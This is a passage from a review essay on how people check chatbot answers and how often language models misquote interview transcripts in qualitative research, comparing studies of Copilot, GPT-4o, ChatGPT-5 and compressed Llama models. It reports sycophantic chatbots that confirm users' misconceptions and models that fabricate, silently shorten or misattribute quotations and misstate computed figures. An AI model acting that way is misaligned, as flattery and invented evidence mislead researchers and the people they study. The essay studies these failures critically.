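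After adjustment for other factors, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (log-odds coefficient 0.72, p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but the coefficient for right answers was nearly as large, at 0.66, and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). For all answers combined, it was 0.47 (p = 0.077). The estimates for wrong and right answers are too close to show that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong. A simpler reading is that warmth makes people modestly more likely to agree in general, though the evidence for this is borderline.

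Warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants checked an answer or got it right. The difference between the versions was also small, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.78 on average, against 5.66 for the warm version). Only seven people mentioned tone when the team asked how they had decided what to trust. Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that warmth works without people noticing, but it is equally consistent with warmth having very little effect.

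At least one experiment points the other way. Blanchard and colleagues include a 2025 study by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin in which people took a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones. According to its title, politeness made users less susceptible to the hallucinations. Politeness and warmth are not the same, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't support a general rule about friendly chatbots.

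Agreement with the user may matter more than friendliness. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo (2025) studied novices working on complex problems with two chatbots, one that confirmed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The novices relied too heavily on the one that agreed with them but rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent did not notice the sycophancy. An analyst who asks a chatbot for passages showing that care workers resent the tablet is in a similar position, but has no second chatbot for comparison.

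### What a chat window does not show

A chat window usually does not show which of the twelve home-care interviews the model received, what temperature setting it used, or where the software cut off a long file. To find out where a claim came from, an analyst has to ask the model, whose answer may be unreliable, or go back to the transcripts.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two common failures in chatbots that analyse data by writing and running code, neither of which a reader can see in the answer. In one, the code computes the right figure but the model misstates it. In the other, the model leaves out a step, such as a filter. If a chatbot reports that nine of the twelve care workers mention loneliness, nothing in the sentence would show that it had misread a correct count or failed to exclude the interviewer's questions.

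Showing where claims come from is an obvious remedy. In an experiment where every statement was true, participants who saw citations to the underlying analysis rated the statements as more accurate than did participants who saw no explanation. That added confidence is welcome when the statements are true, but a citation can also make a false statement more credible if nobody opens it.

People often don't open the sources a chatbot links to. Yazan and colleagues instructed their chatbot always to link to its sources and made sure the links worked, but these links accounted for only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. People who wanted to check mostly looked elsewhere, helped by a search button under the chatbot. Even so, in the experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. Blanchard and colleagues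 suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without helping anyone test it.

Highlighting possible errors shows readers where to look. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an early field experiment, from 2024, at the consulting firm Accenture. The firm's business researchers reviewed text from a language model with a tool that marked possible errors and omissions. This extra friction could raise accuracy without significantly lengthening the task. Marking omissions matters because a missing point leaves nothing on the page to make readers suspicious.

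A later experiment was less encouraging. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic and estimation problems. They tested three measures: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the model's least certain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Some grew more confident after relying on the model when they should not have.

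The difference may be that Accenture's tool marked possible faults that a professional could look up, while readers learn from highlighted uncertain words only that something nearby might be wrong. For interview research, software could mark a quotation that does not occur in the transcript, or list the interviews that an answer does not quote. It would be much harder to mark a theme that misrepresents the interviews quoted to support it.

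### Answers that arrive finished

An analyst who codes by hand has many chances to notice a mistake. The code "medication error" may seem reasonable for the passage about Mrs Hale until she gathers all the passages under that code and finds that the others are about missed pills. A chatbot can deliver codes, themes, quotations and a polished discussion in one answer, so the analyst may never see the passages side by side. Schroeder and colleagues warn that tools which automate this work could reduce the time researchers spend with their data, and so how deeply they understand it.

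The closest test is a 2026 experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise. The team planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers and recorded how 77 people used them to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who relied too much on the model often skipped understanding the task for themselves. They copied whole paragraphs, searched the text only roughly and sometimes accepted misinformation despite hesitating over it. The least reliant people read carefully and moved through the material in small steps.

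This fits the idea that slow reading exposes errors, but nobody was assigned to read slowly, and people who do may be careful in everything, including how they treat a chatbot. The same problem affects a survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025), also covered in the review. Workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. An experiment that made half its participants read the transcripts before seeing the model's themes would provide stronger evidence than either study.

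### What researchers do when someone is watching

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed sixteen academics using chatbots for tasks from their own research, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. The participants worked for thirty minutes over a video call, thinking aloud, and then answered questions. They learned only at the end that the study was about how people verify answers.

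Visani Scozzi and colleagues found seven factors behind the decision to check an answer or accept it:

- the type of task
- how important checking seemed for the research
- the cost of checking compared with its benefit
- how accurate the answer looked
- how far the participant trusted the tool
- whether the answer seemed relevant to the prompt
- whether the conversation stayed consistent

Summarising a paper is the task most like interpretive analysis. Participants checked some claims in summaries of papers they already knew, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. One participant, who had already looked at the paper, noticed that the summary named GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4V, but she let it pass because it didn't affect her purpose. She also noticed that the chatbot had merged two items in a list. Someone who had never opened the paper would have had no reason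 to suspect either error. This is some of the best support for the idea that reading the source exposes errors, although it comes from a handful of people.

Participants weighed the effort of checking against the importance of the information, and often put checking off. Six said they would check once they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other research output. Visani Scozzi and colleagues doubt that this point always comes, especially for new researchers who use a chatbot to understand unfamiliar concepts. An analyst who does check later may already have built other ideas on the unchecked claim.

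Trust could change within a single conversation. One participant doubted a quotation in a summary, looked it up, and found that its two halves came from separate sentences in the same paragraph. The participant judged the quotation correct, but unless the chatbot had marked the join, it had altered the quotation. Because the check seemed to have succeeded, the participant did not check the next two quotations or the one before it. As models quote more accurately, more checks will succeed, so researchers may feel less need to keep checking.

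The team calls another factor an "illusion of relevance". Answers often began by paraphrasing the prompt, which made the rest seem relevant. One researcher wanted papers on storytelling in participatory design. The first answer mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph but suggested no papers about it. The researcher noticed only after the next answer, first suspected their own prompt, and had to reread the conversation to work out what had happened. A model asked about loneliness in the home-care interviews could likewise open with a confident sentence about loneliness and then quote passages about being busy.

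Participants who decided to check had several ways of doing so, and all of them had weaknesses.

| What researchers did | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot for sources | One researcher asked three times and received invented references in academic format, along with the same two links. |
| Looked up a reference to see whether it existed | Some links led to missing pages or to the wrong page. |
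| Judged a source by its journal, date and authors | The answers lacked some of these details, so researchers had to look elsewhere. |
| Opened the source and searched for the claim | The chatbot had reworded the passage, or the researcher could not remember its exact wording. |
| Asked again in more precise terms | One answer remained unclear, and the researcher went back to a familiar paper. |
| Compared the answer with the prompt | This was slow, because the opening matched the prompt and later paragraphs did not. |
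| Used another AI tool | Having a second tool summarise the original paper worked, but required downloading the paper and uploading it again. |

The failed text searches matter most for interview research. When a search for a claim finds nothing, the model may have invented the claim or only paraphrased the source. This ambiguity doesn't arise for quotations, which should match the transcript word for word.

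The observed behaviour probably makes researchers look more careful than they are. Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that they could not see most quick decisions not to check, because people think aloud more about doubts than about things they accept. The sample is also small, and nobody in it was analysing their own interviews. An analyst who had conducted the interviews would remember parts of them and might notice more errors.

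### Warnings

Many chat products display a line saying that the system can make mistakes, which most people already know. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred advice to check results and give feedback.

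Experiments suggest that general warnings have little effect. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), medical students used ChatGPT to reason about diagnoses. Blanchard and colleagues report that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no detectable difference to how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) reduced people's general trust in AI as a source, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

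The largest of these experiments concerns sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. A third group saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning with an added statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

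The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the warning and the kind of trust. Neither warning significantly changed how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, though the margins of error allow a small effect on feeling in the right, up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether labels about hallucination have the same weakness but did not test this. Advice about a quarrel also differs from a claim about a transcript, because a reader can check the claim against the transcript.

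More specific information seems to work better. In a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, people who were told in which situations an AI system tended to fail detected more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. A comparable notice for interview analysis might read "This model tends to quote from the opening pages of long files." An analyst could then check where the quotations come from, whereas a warning that the model "can make mistakes" doesn't tell her what to check.

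### Evidence that users adjust

Surveys indicate that users are more wary of well-written chatbot answers than the studies so far might suggest. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 187 who used language models, 82 percent knew about hallucinations and 68 percent said they had experienced them. Trust remained unchanged for 49 percent, fell slightly for 20 percent and considerably for 31 percent.

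Many participants described trust that depended on the situation. Thirty-eight percent said they always check the output, 51 percent said they check selectively, and 11 percent said they never do. A quarter of participants said they decide based on the consequences of an error. One would trust an answer completely if a mistake did not matter, and 70 to 80 percent if it did. Ryser and colleagues interpret this as calibrated trust, a term from automation research for trust that matches what a system can do.

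The survey does not fully support that conclusion. Adjusting trust to the stakes is sensible, but trust is calibrated only if it also follows accuracy, which the survey did not measure. Some people who claimed to check everything also said they accepted summaries without question. Others lost trust only when the survey showed them a hallucination. Among those who had experienced hallucinations, 58 percent said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. An invented quotation that sounds exactly like a home-care worker would not look poor in quality, and respondents could not report hallucinations they had not noticed.

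Some lawyers and researchers fail to check AI output even when their reputations depend on it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that had recorded 1,434 cases of AI hallucination in legal proceedings by May 2026, and invented references have also appeared in published papers. These cases do not show what share of lawyers or researchers fail to check.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues measured behaviour, and its results are better explained by habit than by participants judging when an answer needed checking. Eighty-two of the 199 participants visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether they looked. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult outside sources. They did better than less trusting participants when the chatbot was right and worse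 when it was wrong, as one would expect from people who mostly agree with it.

Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate overall, perhaps because the team had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. An analyst working with an interview study has an advantage here, because they can check what an interviewee said against the transcript.

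Prior trust may therefore affect whether someone checks an answer more than anything about the answer itself. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, which weakens this evidence. They asked about chatbots in general, but a participant who had just caught the chatbot in an error may have reported less trust as a result.

### Whether ease of use is itself a cause

None of the studies described here shows that ease of use causes people to miss errors. To show this, an experiment would have to give two groups identical model output and the same access to sources. One group would get the output by typing a question, and the other through a procedure that took effort or training. The experiment would then count how many planted errors each group found.

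Two studies cited in a review by Yazan and colleagues partly address whether ease of use makes errors easier to miss. Anderl and colleagues (2024) found that people considered information more credible, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies in it, when it was presented in a conversation rather than in static text. This comparison isolates the effect of the conversational form but doesn't test ease of use, because a static article is no harder to use than a chatbot. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) compared search based on a language model with conventional search for people choosing a car. Users were more satisfied with the language model even when their decisions were less accurate. But the two tools gave them different information, so convenience may not explain the result.

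Other experiments add friction to make the work harder. Accenture's highlighting raised accuracy, but it also showed people where to look. When Bo, Wan and Anderson made participants work out the answer from the advice, participants relied on the advice less in some settings but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Effort alone seems to make people more reluctant to use advice, which helps only when the advice is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that research has not yet shown whether AI advisers provided by organisations reduce scrutiny compared with ordinary search or people's usual sources.

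There is better evidence that AI literacy helps users avoid chatbot errors than that difficulty does. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with seven terms related to AI and chatbots. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of choosing the correct answer were about one and a half times as high for each additional standard deviation of self-rated familiarity (a coefficient of 0.41, p = 0.012). More literate participants did not check measurably more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. This result is a correlation, and familiarity with AI vocabulary is a rough measure of understanding AI. But it fits the argument of Simons and colleagues that an accessible tool still requires knowledge, even if people can start using it without that knowledge.

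An interface that is harder to use would not necessarily give researchers the knowledge needed to catch errors. A researcher using programmatic access instead of a chat window could record which of the twelve interviews went into the model and under what settings. But the model would still return themes in the same fluent prose, and someone would still have to check them against the transcripts.

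## How often models misquote and misreport in published tests

A few research teams have checked models' output against transcripts and counted the errors. One team found that Copilot had invented more than half of its quotations, while another researcher traced every quotation in a sample of GPT-4o's output back to the transcripts. The results differ partly because the studies used different models in different ways, and partly because they counted different things as errors.

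### Copilot on five published studies

The highest rate comes from the Copilot test by Jowsey and colleagues. They looked for health studies whose authors had published both an analysis and the data behind it, and preferred older ones because their authors were unlikely to have used generative AI. Five studies qualified, on subjects ranging from parents with traits of borderline personality disorder to disputes over food labels at the World Trade Organization. Much of the data was held by the UK Data Service, which allowed only closed systems that do not train on what users upload. That ruled out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the results apply only to Copilot as it was in September 2024.

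The team uploaded each data set whole and used one prompt to tell Copilot to get to know the data, code it, group the codes into themes, refine the themes, check their accuracy and document the whole process. The report had to present four to eight themes, with quotations and the number of participants supporting each, in no more than 800 words. Eight themes at 100 words each would leave no room to describe the process. Copilot answered in one to two minutes. The team ran the prompt three times on each data set but appraised only the first output, so the test doesn't show how much the error rate varies between runs.

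Two researchers appraised each output independently. They also checked the quotations in the five published papers in the same way.

| Average across the five studies | Word for word | Modified | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 36.0% | 6.5% | 57.5% |
| Published papers | 79.1% | 6.2% | 14.8% |

The averages work out to 33 fabricated quotations among Copilot's 58, and 15 among the 127 in the published papers. One sentence in the article mistakenly gives the share of quotations Copilot fabricated as 44.5 percent, which is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the five results were spread. The same error affects the rate of modified quotations in that sentence.

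Copilot's performance differed greatly between data sets. All 14 of its quotations for the interviews about careers in health care were accurate. Of the eight it returned for the interviews about parenting, seven were fabricated and one was modified. An average of 57.5 percent describes neither result. Four of the five outputs contained at least one fabrication.

Some of the fabricated quotes don't sound like speech. One, from a study of health policy after Brexit, begins "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue", which reads like an analyst's summary. Copilot seems to have put its own summary in quotation marks. An attentive reader might suspect that sentence, but not one that sounds like a participant.

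Quotations classed as "modified" can be more misleading than the term suggests. One source document reported that a 2014 study in New Zealand had compared four kinds of food label and found traffic-light labels the best at communicating nutritional content. Copilot's version states only that the traffic-light system "was the best way" to do so. The team classed this as modified, a category for quotations whose message is unchanged. But Copilot had turned one study's finding into a general fact, a change that would matter to a policy researcher.

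Copilot also didn't report how many participants supported each theme in any of the five outputs, though the prompt had asked for this. Overall, its themes overlapped little with the published ones, partly because the prompt didn't mention that two of the studies used discursive analysis, which examines how social context shapes the way people talk. In a study of peer educators in India, by contrast, three of Copilot's five themes were close to the researchers' own.

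### What the figure for human researchers means

The team could not trace 14.8 percent of the quotations in the published papers, but researchers did not necessarily make them up. One of the papers, by Merkel and colleagues, drew on 54 interviews, but the archive held only 15 of them. The team could not find any quotation from the other 39, so it counted those quotations as potentially fabricated. Jowsey and colleagues say these quotations are plausibly genuine, in which case the human rate would be much lower.

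A second paper, by Arora and colleagues, is harder to explain. They published their full data set, but some of their quotations are not in it. Another is recognisable but includes advice about "cleaning used masks" that is not in the transcript. The team wrote to both research groups and received no reply.

Missing files cannot explain Copilot's untraceable quotations in the same way, because the team searched for them in the data Copilot had received. If anything, the comparison makes Copilot look better than it was. It also shows that a published quotation is not automatically a reliable standard for judging a model's quotation.

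Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues later replaced two supplementary tables and a supplementary figure that they said were incorrect (*Correction*, November 2025). One of the tables lists the quotations reported by the researchers and by Copilot, and the figure compares their accuracy. The notice lists no change to the tables in the article itself, so the averages above stand as published. Recounting individual quotations requires the replacement files.

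### A second attempt on one of the data sets

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, argues that Copilot's failures came largely from the way the team used it. The paper also answers the open letter that rejects generative AI for reflexive research, but its objections to the Copilot test are practical. The team uploaded more than twenty interviews at once, and De Paoli argues that models cope badly with very large inputs and do better when each step has its own prompt. De Paoli also argues that researchers should revise a procedure several times before judging it.

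To test this, De Paoli reanalysed the parenting interviews, from which Copilot had produced no accurate quotations. The interviews come from Dunn and colleagues' study of 12 parents and 21 practitioners who work with such parents. In December 2025, De Paoli used scripts to send the transcripts to GPT-4o one at a time, through a programming interface rather than a chat window. He prompted the model to produce a set of codes, each with a name, a description and a supporting quotation, and later to compare the codes, merge duplicates and group the rest into themes. He set the temperature to zero for coding and 0.1 for themes.

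The model produced 273 codes, each with its own quotation, and later steps merged the codes into 84. It also produced themes about practitioners, a group that Copilot had ignored. De Paoli found that 20 of the quotations also appeared in Dunn and colleagues' paper, then checked a sample of 21 against the transcripts. De Paoli reports finding all 21, though the model had shortened four. The paper doesn't say how De Paoli chose the sample, and some of the other 252 quotations could still be fabricated.

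The prompt may have made less difference than its wording suggests. It set a minimum of 150 words per quotation, but the quotations printed in the paper have fewer than 40. Short quotations give a model fewer chances to make a copying error, so the model's failure to meet the minimum may have improved its accuracy.

### Shortened quotations

De Paoli prints one of the altered quotations beside its source. In the source, a practitioner says the service wants parents to attend group therapy, "but there's never any childcare or school holidays or whatever". The practitioner then says "that again is a basic", breaks off, and starts again with "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o cut fourteen words from the middle without an ellipsis, so its version ends "but there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide".

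De Paoli calls this an ellipsis and compares it to the tightening that guides to academic writing recommend. The model may have been following the transcript, which De Paoli says already contains dots. The human authors also tidied the passage: they added a comma and ended the quotation before the end of the sentence.

The model's version keeps the basic complaint but drops three details. It no longer mentions school holidays as a separate obstacle. It omits the practitioner's view that childcare is a basic provision, along with the word "again", which suggests that other basic things are missing too. It also removes the false start, so a speaker who was searching for words now sounds fluent. These omissions don't matter for a count of services without childcare, but the missing words may be the most useful ones in the passage for an analysis of how practitioners talk about the limits of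 their service.

Jowsey and colleagues would probably have classed this quotation as modified. It isn't word for word, so it can't count as correct. Their definition of fabrication includes quotations that are partly absent from the data, and the joined phrase "childcare we need" is absent. But they applied that label only to quotations with no similar sentence in the data, and a search for three-word fragments would have found a similar sentence here immediately.

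If the other three shortened quotations are similar, De Paoli's sample contains 17 correct quotations, four modified and none fabricated. That is far better than Copilot's result on the same interviews, but the share of modified quotations is higher than in Dunn and colleagues' paper, where Jowsey and colleagues classed 3 of 60 as modified. With only 21 quotations in De Paoli's sample, that difference could be due to chance.

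### Why the two tests cannot identify the cause

The two tests can't establish that working through interviews one at a time prevents fabrication, because they differed in almost every way.

| | Copilot test | De Paoli's reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Copilot, with no underlying model named | GPT-4o |
| Date | September 2024 | December 2025 |
| Settings | Those of the chat product | Temperature 0 for coding, 0.1 for themes |
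| Input | Whole data set | One interview at a time |
| Task | Every step in one 800-word report | Separate prompts for codes, duplicates and themes |
| Quotations checked | All those in the first output | 21 of 273 |
| Checked by | Two researchers independently | The author of the procedure |

The quotations also served different purposes. Copilot had to illustrate themes about a whole data set, so it may have generated a claim first and then a sentence to fit it. GPT-4o had to match a quotation to a code with a single interview in its context window, so suitable words were available, and the code did not have to apply to other interviewees.

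In one part of the Copilot test, all 14 quotations were correct even though Copilot received all 15 interviews about health-care careers at once, with the same overloaded prompt. This result counts against De Paoli's claim that asking for every step at once "simply cannot work". The procedure may make fabrications more likely, perhaps depending on the length or format of the files, but it does not always produce them.

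An experiment could separate the explanations by giving one model the same transcripts either all together or one at a time, with either a single prompt or several. The same people would then check every quotation without knowing which of the four conditions it came from. Until someone does this, the case for smaller inputs rests mostly on what is known about copying and long documents. That is still a good enough reason to use them, since they take little extra work.

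### One focus group and three error rates

Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, show how much an error rate depends on how errors are defined. In October 2025 they asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT (a set of prompts that runs on ChatGPT) to develop codes from a focus group transcript of about 12,000 words. In the two-hour session, seven people with long-term health conditions had discussed a proposed AI tool for physical activity. The models had to support each code with a verbatim quotation and its segment number. They were also told not to code the facilitators' speech, which the transcript clearly labelled.

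A researcher then compared every cited passage with the transcript and with the code it was supposed to support.

| | ChatGPT-5 | QualiGPT | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages cited | 34 | 55 | 79 |
| No match | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Partial match | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Facilitator's words | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The average error rate is 1.2 percent when only passages with no match are counted, which Hill and colleagues call the strict hallucination rate. Adding the facilitators' words raises it to 8.6 percent, and adding the partial matches raises it to 12.4 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet ties for best on the strict measure but does much worse than ChatGPT-5 once the facilitators' words are included.

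Even the strict rate may include real quotations, because a passage could fail to match if its words were not in the transcript or if they didn't support the code. At most two of the 168 passages were therefore fabricated, and possibly neither was.

Hill and colleagues regard coding a facilitator's words as a less serious error than citing unsupported evidence, because it usually reflects a failure to follow instructions. That seems too lenient for interpretive work. If a facilitator asks whether people worry about their data and the model codes the question as evidence of worry, the finding comes from the research team. This is the same error as attributing to the home-care worker her manager's claim that the tablet "gives us more time with people". The error is easy to catch when the transcript labels speakers, because a script can list every quotation that came from a facilitator.

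The test used only one transcript, on a subject that is probably common in models' training data, and the team warns that performance could be worse on less familiar or more emotional material. Two human analysts also coded the transcript, but the team did not report the same check on the analysts' quotations, so there is no human error rate for comparison.

### A 2026 model with checked quotations

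In *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts*, Beck, Cucinella and colleagues (2026) used a newer model for a more limited task. At a conference workshop, five groups each worked with a stroke survivor to design an aid for an everyday activity, such as cycling or opening a blister pack of pills. The researchers gave each group's discussion transcript to Copilot, by then running GPT-5.5. The prompt asked for the group's final design, the ten most important considerations behind it, and up to five considerations raised by the patient, each with a verbatim quotation and its location.

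The researchers checked every quotation against the transcripts but do not report an error count or rate. They cite the rates from Hill and colleagues as a reason for human checking. Their paper prints the model's answers for two groups beside extractions the researchers made independently, which allows some comparison.

For the cycling group, seven of the model's ten quotations about the design come from the first part of a transcript with at least nine parts. The human extraction also covers parts three, six and seven, including the patient's remark that balance "scares me the most". The model may have covered such remarks when answering the separate question about the patient, but the pattern resembles Copilot's reliance on opening pages two years earlier. One group is too little evidence to say the problem persists in newer models, but it is worth checking for.

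The model and the human extraction also sometimes disagree about where a quote appears. The model places a sentence about practising "anticipatory postural adjustments" in part one, while the human extraction places it in part two. Unless someone said it twice, one of them is wrong. Checking only whether the words occur somewhere in the transcript would miss this error.

A quotation could match the English text verbatim and still misreport what the patient said, because the groups spoke mostly Spanish. One program transcribed the recordings, another translated them into English, and a Spanish-speaking researcher checked the translation of one group's transcript.

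### Small models on a researcher's own computer

Some researchers cannot send confidential interviews to an outside company, so they run a small model on their own computer. To make it fit, they often compress it by storing its internal numbers with fewer bits. Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye (2026), in *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification*, measured how this compression affects interview analysis. Using 82 interviews about privacy at work, they tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in its uncompressed form, which uses 16 bits per number, and in ten compressed versions that use 2 to 8 bits.

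The researchers counted the share of the model's statements that the transcript did not support. Thirty-three interviewees knew a lot about privacy, and the other 49 often described it in vague or unusual terms.

| Version of the model | Experts' interviews | Non-experts' interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2% | 22% |
| Best 4-bit version | 5% | 25% |
| Best 3-bit version | 20% | 40% |
| Worst 2-bit version | 34% | 54% |

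The team then had the model check its own themes, quotations and counts against the transcript and remove whatever lacked support. For non-experts' interviews, the error rate fell from 22 to 9 percent in the uncompressed model and from 54 to 34 percent in the worst compressed one.

These figures need more caution than the paper gives them. In all eleven versions, the rate for non-experts is exactly 20 percentage points above the rate for experts, and exactly 8 points above it after the checking step. The share of invented keywords, a separate measure, also matches the share of unsupported statements in every case. Independent measurements would hardly ever match so exactly, and the paper does not explain why these do. Heavy compression plausibly increases errors, but the exact rates are a poor basis for planning a study.

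The definition of support is also generous. Adeseye and colleagues accepted generated text if it appeared in the transcript or if its similarity to a passage was at least 0.80 out of 1. People checked by hand only when the automatic comparison was inconclusive. The care worker's sentence would almost certainly pass even if a model dropped "anyway" from it.

### Descriptions of errors and tests of other abilities

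Some studies are more useful for their descriptions of errors than for their error counts. *Evaluation of large language models within GenAI in qualitative research* (2025) compares GPT-4o with human analysts on interviews about how the pandemic affected the sexual and reproductive health of girls and young women in rural western Kenya. Two investigators who reviewed the output did not dispute the subthemes, though they thought some were too minor to present as themes. GPT-4o did worse with quotations. It was inconsistent at choosing ones that strongly supported a theme, and it altered some of them, with changes ranging from a single word to cuts and combinations that modified the meaning. GPT-4o also identified numerous relevant biases, most related to its training data and lack of cultural understanding.

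Examples in a prompt may cause errors. *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data* (2025) tests a model on interviews about people who have died by suicide, using prompts that included a few worked examples of the task. Researchers rated most of the model's summaries as good and about a fifth as poor. Hallucination was infrequent but serious, and the invented content often had the same sentence structure as the examples. It may therefore help to compare any doubtful passage with the prompt as well as with the transcript.

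Prompts that allow paraphrase can also make quotations hard to verify. In *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* (2026), a study of patients with cancer, researchers first let Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 summarise what people had said. They found this problem in a test on 20 online comments and changed the prompt to require verbatim quotations.

Much of the research measures abilities other than accurate quoting and reporting. *Large Language Models for Thematic Summarization in Qualitative Health Care Research* (Castellanos, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether models can help interpret topics that software has found in posts to an online forum for nurses. *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Bai and Finkelstein, 2026) compares how closely themes from different models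 and workflows match human themes in three health studies. A model can score well on such a comparison and still misquote participants, because it can support a correct theme with an invented quotation.

Reviews have a similar limitation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (2026) notes hallucinated, fabricated or inaccurate output in two of four studies that used models for inductive content analysis, a method that builds categories from the text. This count shows that such errors turn up often in research, but it doesn't measure how many quotations are wrong.

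### Few tests of current models

Few published tests of misquotation in interview analysis use models released in 2026. The workshop study with GPT-5.5 is the closest, but it gives no error rate. Even recent papers often use older models. *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*, from October 2026, uses a tool based on GPT-4o to analyse interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from fistula surgery. *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, from August 2026, compares human coding with coding by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025.

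The best evidence about newer models comes from other kinds of text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested fourteen models on clinical guidelines, and most quoted correctly at least 94 percent of the time. It would therefore be wrong to assume that current models still invent more than half of their quotations, as Copilot did in 2024. But the result can't be used as an error rate for interviews, because guidelines are tidier than speech full of false starts and the test questions had answers in the text.

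### How the definition changes the rate

Suppose a model returns 40 quotations from the twelve home-care interviews. One is invented, and three are missing a word or a clause. Four are worded accurately, but the model attributes the interviewer's words to care workers. Two more are accurate but don't support their codes. The error rate is 2.5 percent if only the invented quotation counts. It rises to 10 percent if the altered quotations also count, 20 percent if the misattributed ones are added, and 25 percent if the ones that don't support their codes are included too.

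The fabrication rate also depends on whether the unit is a quotation or a whole report. Copilot fabricated 57 percent of its quotations in the five health studies, but 80 percent of its reports contained a fabrication. Someone deciding whether to trust a single quotation needs the per-quotation rate, while an editor deciding whether to check a whole report needs the per-report rate.

Hallucination rates on other tasks also depend on the definition used. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) examines 300 medical references generated by GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Fifty-five percent contained some inaccuracy, but only 28.3 percent referred to a publication that did not exist, and either figure could be reported as the hallucination rate.

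The rates in the table below come from different tasks and materials, so they can't be used to rank the models. The useful comparisons are between rates from the same study.

| Study | Model | Task | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jowsey and colleagues | Copilot, 2024 | Themes and quotations from five whole data sets | Fabricated quotations | 57.5% |
| | | | Fabricated or modified quotations | 64.0% |
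| | | | Reports with at least one fabrication | 80% |
| De Paoli | GPT-4o | Codes and quotations, one interview at a time | Quotations with no source in the transcripts | 0 of 21 |
| | | | The same, plus shortened quotations | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| Hill and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, QualiGPT | Codes and quotations from one focus group | Passages that do not match the transcript or code | 1.2% |
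| | | | The same, plus facilitators' words | 8.6% |
| | | | The same, plus partial matches | 12.4% |
| Adeseye and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, uncompressed | Themes and quotations from 82 interviews | Unsupported statements | 2% for experts, 22% for non-experts |
| *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | Medical references | Publications that do not exist | 28.3% |
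| | | | Any inaccuracy in a reference | 55.0% |

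## Deciding what to give the model and setting up the analysis

Before choosing a model, a researcher has to decide which parts of the analysis, if any, to delegate. Qualitative researchers disagree sharply about this, and the answer depends on the kind of study and the task.

### Whether to delegate interpretation

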